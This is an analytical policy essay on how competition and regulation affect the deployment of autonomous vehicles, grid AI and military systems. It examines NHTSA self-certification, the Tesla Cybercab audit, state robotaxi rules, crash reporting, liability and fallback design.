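Competition alone doesn't determine how careful a company is, because companies in the same market have behaved differently. Waymo expanded slowly while Uber cut the number of staff in its test cars, and Cadillac monitored its drivers far more closely than Tesla did.

The race models offer a partial answer, because in them a competitor that has fallen behind takes more risks. This fits Uber, which was far behind Waymo, and Waymo, which had the longest lead. It fits Cruise less well, because Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco more than a year before Waymo did and so was hardly behind there. The most visible pressure on Cruise came from the revenue targets it and General Motors had set. Waymo also did not slow down after Cruise took its cars off the road, though it might have if it had been moving quickly out of fear of Cruise.

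The best evidence from timing comes from China, where other carmakers announced driver assistance for cheap cars within weeks of BYD doing so. This looks like a response to a rival and shows that competition spread the technology quickly, but it doesn't show that any of those firms skipped a test.

Electric utilities, which face little competition, have been slow to let AI control anything important. This fits the theory that competition causes premature deployment, but regulation could also explain it. Comparing companies within the sector is more useful, because software vendors and home-battery companies work on the same grids but have rivals, and they are moving faster. Still, a monopoly can also be careless, as FirstEnergy was before the 2003 blackout.

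Armies don't compete for customers, although their suppliers do. In Ukraine, the enemy is both the rival and the reason soldiers need better weapons, so competition and public need would lead to the same behaviour, and the evidence can't separate them. The United States is a better test because it isn't fighting the war it is preparing for. Its hurried drone and boat programmes look like a race with China, even though the drones were late. The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft don't fit the theory that competition is the cause, because they happened in a war against a much weaker opponent.

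Overall, competition better explains why a whole industry is in a hurry than which company will have a disaster. How a company is run, how much money it has left and whether anyone can stop it are more useful for predicting that.

### What experts think

Many specialists are more worried about competition than this record alone would justify. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and the experts saw one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. Each rated only the risks they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in "competitive dynamics". The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

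On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The 95% interval, from 12.0% to 21.6%, reflects uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, not the range in which the true risk must lie. Competitive dynamics tied for first among the 24 risks on average severity. But when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, it was not among the five most popular answers. People who study a risk may understand it best, or they may have chosen to study it because it already worried them.

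With practical, affordable precautions, the estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. One expert thought avoiding the worst outcomes "only requires a little bit of coordination". But each survey respondent had to imagine what the precautions would be, so the drop can't show that any particular policy would work.

The survey also concerns harm on a much larger scale than a car crash. It defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and classed an accident that killed up to 99 people as only "substantial". A large blackout could reach the financial threshold, but the deaths in the robotaxi and Tesla cases combined fall far short of a million. The researchers add that their panel was not chosen for skill at forecasting, and that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as much more likely than good forecasters do.

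The experts were given a definition that already said competition makes companies release unsafe systems. They estimated how bad the results would be, not whether competition was the cause. Their answers are useful evidence of what informed people fear and of what they think governments should work on, but the answers can't replace a comparison between firms with and without strong rivals.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged racing to deploy AI as a risk. This is weak evidence that the companies aren't racing, since a company has little to gain by telling investors that its rivals make it less careful. Boeing's staff, for example, wrote down the link between MCAS and training costs in 2013, but outsiders learned of it only after the crashes.

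## Which rules let unready systems through, and what would close the gaps?

Competition can put an unready system in control only where the rules allow it. In the United States, a company doesn't need federal permission to sell a self-driving car, and no federal test checks whether the car's software can drive. Britain, China and many other countries are moving towards requiring approval before sale, but much of the approval system was still unfinished in late 2026. Power grid standards hardly cover machine-learning software.

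### Self-certification and recalls

The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers self-certify that their cars meet the standards, and NHTSA investigates if a certified car appears not to. This works well for brakes, because anyone can measure a stopping distance and catch a false claim.

Federal standards cover the vehicle, while states test and license the person who drives it. Software that replaces the driver counts as part of the vehicle, so it takes no driving test, and regulators wrote the federal standards on the assumption that a human would drive. NHTSA acknowledged the gap in July 2026, when it ruled on an application from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The agency wrote that there were "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is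 a win for Tesla, too* (2026). It could assess whether the car stopped as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but not whether the software would brake when it needed to. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car can therefore meet every federal standard even if it drives badly.

NHTSA's main power applies once a car is on the road. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must recall the car, which for software usually means sending an update. Zoox recently recalled its software because of how its cars drove in heavy smoke (TTNews, *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*). Investigators usually discover a defect from the incidents it causes, so even a quick update comes after the public has been exposed to it.

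### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) loosened the requirements. Under it, a company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. The same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing, but only when an automated driving system was involved. If a car on driver assistance hits a wall and needs towing, the company doesn't have to report the crash unless it meets one of the other criteria.

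Companies report minor robotaxi crashes monthly, but they can leave out a crash with less than $1,000 of damage if another vehicle hit the robotaxi. They also no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The changes helped cut the estimated paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Most of the lost paperwork was probably of little use, but without the monthly reports it is harder to tell whether a company had no crashes or forgot to report them.

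The order has never covered near misses or mileage, which are some of the most useful information. It defines a crash as a physical impact, so companies don't have to report under it when a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add either kind of data because it uses the order to find defects, not to compare companies. The agency can still ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

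The order also lets companies claim confidentiality for the three items that Tesla blacks out, including the description of the crash. A company that fails to report can be penalized up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA replaces it. The agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, and its proposal may require companies to report mileage and fleet size after all, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

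### The Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab has tested the limits of self-certification. The two-seat robotaxi has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting every applicable standard, then put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The agency opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

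A week later, the agency sent Tesla 21 questions, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). NHTSA quoted the brake standard, which says "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control," and asked how a car without a brake pedal could comply. It also asked about temporary controls. If Tesla attached a wheel and pedals to certify the car and then removed them, it may have broken a separate law against disabling required safety equipment, though the questions don't establish that it did this.

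Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 6 November that Tesla had replied, but that its public response was a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning behind the certification.

Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead. Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, certified its own vehicle in 2022 and agreed to apply for an exemption only after a standoff of about two years with NHTSA, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). When NHTSA granted the first exemption, it told Zoox to "remove or cover" any statement that the car met the federal standards, The American Bazaar reported. A second exemption, which runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028,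 lets Zoox carry paying passengers in up to 2,500 new vehicles a year.

The exemption also requires Zoox to get operating authorisations from NHTSA, which the agency can widen as the technology matures (NHTSA's summary of the decision). This is like a staged permit, and is the closest the federal government comes to supervising a robotaxi launch. Zoox is subject to these conditions because it asked for an exemption. A company that instead declares its car compliant avoids both the supervision and the limit on the number of cars, unless NHTSA proves that the car doesn't comply.

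If its interpretation stands, Tesla can build as many Cybercabs as it likes, while Zoox, a more cautious rival, works under a cap. The cap doesn't yet restrict Zoox much, because it had only 105 vehicles in its demonstration fleet when it got the exemption. But other companies will notice that the less cautious approach was rewarded, which is a poor incentive for a regulator to create.

Tesla has a reasonable case. As Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, self-certification is the normal procedure. A brake pedal is useless in a car that nobody can drive, and NHTSA itself has proposed dropping the requirement for such vehicles. But the agency maintains that the existing standards apply until it finishes rewriting them.

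The audit's outcome will reveal little about whether the Cybercab drives safely. Tesla could lose because of the missing pedal even if its software were excellent, and a win wouldn't rule out software that regularly fails to detect cyclists.

### Three states, three thresholds

States have filled part of the gap, in very different ways.

| | California | Texas | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company provides before driverless commercial service | Test mileage and a safety case | Written statements that its cars meet the requirements | A written statement that its cars meet the requirements |
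| Who judges the evidence on safety | The state's vehicle department | The company | The company |
| When the state can step in over safety | The risk is unreasonable or a hazard is imminent | A car has caused or is likely to cause serious injury | A car is probably in unsafe mechanical condition and likely to endanger people |

California adopted the strictest rules in April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. For cars, each phase of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must report mileage, hard braking and cars that get stuck. Police can issue notices for traffic violations, and the DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed, location or use in bad weather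 without shutting it down.

The company must also submit a safety case covering at least 14 topics. The department evaluates it and may bring in outside experts, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. The federal government has invited companies to submit voluntary safety assessments for nearly a decade, but it doesn't approve or comment on them, and most have contained only general descriptions. California's rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so two officials could read the same safety case and reach different decisions.

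Texas began enforcing its new law on self-driving cars in May 2026. To apply for authorisation, a company states in writing, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the software fails. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the state "shall approve" any complete application. The authorisation is free and never expires, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

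If a car proves dangerous, the Texas department must usually give the company notice and a reasonable time to fix the problem before suspending it. The company can then delay the suspension further by asking for a review, and can appeal at a hearing. If that hearing doesn't take place within about 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorisation back. The department can act immediately only if the company's paperwork is missing or out of date. California's DMV, by contrast, immediately suspended Cruise's permit when it decided the cars were unsafe.

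Texas also forbids local governments from regulating automated cars. Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stay off the road while children were travelling to school.

Arizona, where Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, now requires a written statement and a plan for dealing with the police before a company runs driverless cars. The promises in the statement resemble those in Texas, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*. The Arizona Legislature's *2025 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2025) lets the state ask questions when a car is probably "not in safe mechanical condition" and likely to endanger people. This may not cover a car whose brakes work perfectly but whose software can't predict a pedestrian's path.

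The Goldwater Institute, a think tank that supports Arizona's approach, sees the state's narrow powers as an advantage because companies know what to expect. It counts 13 companies with permission to test or operate there. Light rules attract companies. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because Uber had refused to get a permit, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona. States can therefore race to the bottom too, each requiring less evidence to avoid losing the industry to a neighbour.

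### Approval before sale

Unlike the American rules, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a car before it can legally drive itself. A named company is then responsible for how the car drives. Withholding safety information from the government can be a crime, which would have been relevant to Cruise's incomplete reports. The Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think a car is self-driving when it isn't. In late 2026 the main authorisation system was not yet running. The government planned to have it ready in the second half of 2027, with a separate permit scheme for earlier taxi and bus pilots.

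The United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 follows a similar principle. Before approving a system, an authority must check how the manufacturer manages safety, examine its safety case and test the vehicle. The manufacturer must then report on how the system performs in service. The regulation was not yet in force in late 2026, and it won't bind the United States, which isn't a party to the underlying agreement.

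China's industry ministry must approve a car model before it can be sold, and it approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. The approvals cover specified roads, at up to 50 km/h for one model and 80 km/h for the other. Robotaxis mostly operate under permits from individual cities. The ministry has also drafted a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving and proposed another for driver assistance.

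Approval before sale would at least have forced someone outside Tesla to examine the Cybercab before it carried passengers. But approval has failed before. The FAA approved the 737 MAX with MCAS, and European authorities approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. In both cases, the regulator depended on the manufacturer for much of what it knew. An official who can't analyse a neural network may approve it because its documentation is well written.

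### Grid standards made for other machines

North America's mandatory grid standards mostly specify results and procedures, and largely let operators choose their own software. For example, an operator must keep frequency within limits and assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. A utility is still responsible if its AI causes it to break a limit, but that responsibility provides no advance evidence of how a learned controller will respond to a failed sensor.

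The cybersecurity standards cover only equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the main grid within 15 minutes. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand usually works too slowly to count, even if operators rely on it. The standards also exclude fleets of home batteries and most local power lines. For the systems they cover, they restrict access and require utilities to check that software changes haven't weakened security. A newly retrained model could make worse decisions without being any less secure, and so pass that check.

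New York's Public Service Commission found in 2026 that it didn't know what AI its utilities were using. It ordered them to file "a complete inventory" and disclose their policies for managing AI, Utility Dive reports. The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. It listed false outputs, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" among the risks. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, said it used AI for customer service and system inspections. The state-owned New York Power Authority has used it to find overgrown vegetation in drone images.

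An inventory is a sensible start, because nobody can supervise software they don't know about. But the order defines AI very broadly, as machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a chatbot that answers billing questions goes on the same list as a program that opens circuit breakers. The commission will learn more if it also asks what each system can switch on or off, and what happens when the system stops working.

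The best international advice is voluntary, so a vendor can ignore it and still sell its product. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advised operators to consider whether they need AI at all, test it before use, keep people responsible for safety, and build in ways to fall back to conventional control. They also warned against letting language models make safety decisions.

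The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, but it covers only part of safety-critical control. It excludes military systems and leaves cars mostly to vehicle law. It classes AI in power grids as high-risk when the AI is a "safety component" in the supply of electricity. The Act's explanatory text describes safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. That description might cover an AI protection system but not a program that schedules power plants for profit.

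Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. But for critical infrastructure, providers normally check their own compliance, with no outside assessor. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by the deadline are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that releases its product before then therefore avoids some compliance costs, so the delay may encourage the rushed releases that the law is supposed to limit.

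### Permits that grow, and reviewers who can say no

The most direct remedy for the missing driving test is a staged permit that lets a company expand only as its evidence improves. California comes closest to this, but its mileage requirements are far too small to show that a car is safe on their own. In the IIHS comparison, human drivers had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that crashed five times as often would average about one such crash in the required 50,000 miles, and would have a 36% chance of having none. That mileage can expose a very unsafe car, but regulators would have to judge a mediocre one almost entirely on its safety case.

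A permit also needs to cover updates after launch, such as the one that apparently introduced Waymo's school-bus fault. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a new review when an autonomous weapon changes substantially. A civilian version could require new evidence for major updates, while letting companies install urgent safety fixes first and justify them afterwards.

The evidence that staged permits reduce injuries is indirect. California stopped Cruise after one serious crash, which shows that a regulator able to withdraw a permit can act quickly. But Waymo compared better with human drivers in Phoenix, where the rules are light, than in San Francisco. The difference may be due more to the cities than to their laws. Waymo's record does show that a careful company doesn't need a strict regulator, but that is little help in dealing with careless companies.

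Independent review depends on the reviewer's incentives, and the inspection studies from New York and Chile show that it becomes less reliable when firms compete for customers who want to pass. In a trial at several hundred industrial plants in Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met pollution limits, and the plants polluted less. The same method could work for safety cases, with a regulator choosing the reviewer and the company paying a fee into a common fund. Judging a neural network is much harder than measuring smoke, so the size of the benefit might be very different.

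### Data and damages

Requiring every operator to report monthly mileage by city and software version would let outsiders judge Waymo's rivals too. NHTSA objects to the extra burden. It expects 67 companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and allows two hours for each report. If each company also spent two hours a month reporting mileage, that would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8%, to the time the whole reporting programme now takes. California already requires mileage data, so the companies operating there have to collect it.

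Near misses are harder to standardise, because one company may count as a near miss what another treats as normal braking. A short list of clear events, such as passing a stopped school bus, running a red light or entering a closed road, would avoid most of that problem. Companies might respond by looking less carefully for their own mistakes, so the law would need to punish concealment much more heavily than the mistakes themselves.

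Liability matters because a firm in the launch game waits only if it bears more than about 83% of the harm. California requires a company to show it can pay $5 million in damages. The jury in the Benavides case valued the harm from a single crash at about $129 million. A start-up with only the required $5 million would pay about 4% of such a loss.

Britain protects victims more simply. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Victims don't have to prove a software defect to have their hospital treatment paid for. The Swiss Re study of Waymo suggests that insurers can base premiums on actual risk when an operator shares its mileage, so the case for compulsory insurance depends partly on better data.

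Full liability can also make firms too cautious. A robotaxi company that must pay the full cost of its crashes isn't paid for the deaths its cars prevent, so it might hold back a car that is already safer than the average human driver. A court could reduce this problem by holding the company liable only if a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash.

### Standards that rivals share

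A common minimum standard can reassure a company that its competitors must also wait for better evidence before deploying. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project with an industry body linked to SAE to develop the first performance standards for automated driving, according to the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The standards are unlikely to arrive before 2029, but robotaxi companies are expanding now.

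American aviation offers some encouragement. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers and regulators formed a team that shared safety data and agreed on precautions. The team reports that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft and training would have caused some of that drop without any cooperation. Airlines also had a strong reason to share data, since passengers frightened by one airline's crash may avoid the others too.

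Robotaxi companies could begin by sharing a library of dangerous situations. Cruise's discovery that its car might pull over with a person underneath would have helped every competitor, and sharing it would not have revealed how Cruise's software worked. A government should supervise any agreement that goes further, because cooperation between competitors can harm the public, as it did when carmakers colluded over pollution rules.

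### Fallbacks that match the danger

Texas law requires a robotaxi to be able to reach a "stable and stopped condition" if its driving system fails. But stopping can itself be dangerous. Cruise's car dragged a woman along the street while trying to pull over safely. Requiring a fallback is useful only if someone has tested it in the situations where it could do harm.

The amount of proof should depend on what happens when the system fails.

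| If the system fails | A suitable fallback |
|---|---|
| A repair crew goes to the wrong transformer | An engineer compares the AI's advice with other records |
| A robotaxi blocks a fire engine | Remote staff who answer quickly, and an order that keeps the fleet out of the area |
| 100,000 batteries start charging together | A random delay in each battery that the trading software can't override |
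| A grid controller shuts down power plants | Conventional automatic protection that doesn't use the AI or its data |

California has adopted something like the second measure. Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and local officials can order a fleet to start leaving an area within two minutes. The last two measures need to work without human help, because people would react too slowly, as in the Spanish blackout.

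Simple fallbacks have an advantage over reviews of the AI itself because engineers can test them thoroughly. A utility can switch off an AI controller during a quiet period every month to see whether the conventional system takes over, which also keeps operators in practice. But conventional equipment can fail too, as the blackout in Chile showed, and a fallback that limits the AI too tightly may remove the benefit of having it. Fallbacks are most convincing where a modest limit prevents a large disaster, as the random delay does.

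### What the critics say

The best-supported objection to safety rules is that old ones can delay good technology without protecting anyone. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, supported Zoox's exemption and argues for performance standards instead of outdated design requirements. The brake-pedal rule is one such requirement. This argument supports replacing such rules with a test of driving performance, but the United States is removing the old requirements before it has written the new ones.

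Complying with rules also costs money, which is hardest on small firms. A large company can spread the expense of a safety case over thousands of cars, while a start-up may have only ten. Established companies may also help write standards that suit their own designs. For a start-up, the safety case is a bigger obstacle than California's mileage requirement, since ten cars driving 100 miles a day would complete each phase in 50 days. Regulators could help by publishing sample cases and accepting shorter ones for small, slow fleets, which expose fewer people to danger.

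The argument that strict rules would let China win is common among politicians but weak for cars, because China also requires approval before sale and has tightened its rules in response to crashes. A Chinese robotaxi in San Francisco would also need the same permits as an American one. The argument is stronger for weapons, because no common regulator can make an enemy wait, but an army still gains nothing by fielding drones that fail in battle.

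Carmakers and the federal government also complain that each state has different rules. A company that operates in 20 states might have to prepare 20 sets of documents, and some of California's design requirements may conflict with federal authority, as Covington notes. State and federal politicians have promised to overturn the California rules. One national standard would be better than 50 state standards if it tested how well the cars drive. But if Congress overrode the states before such a standard existed, robotaxi companies would mostly certify themselves.
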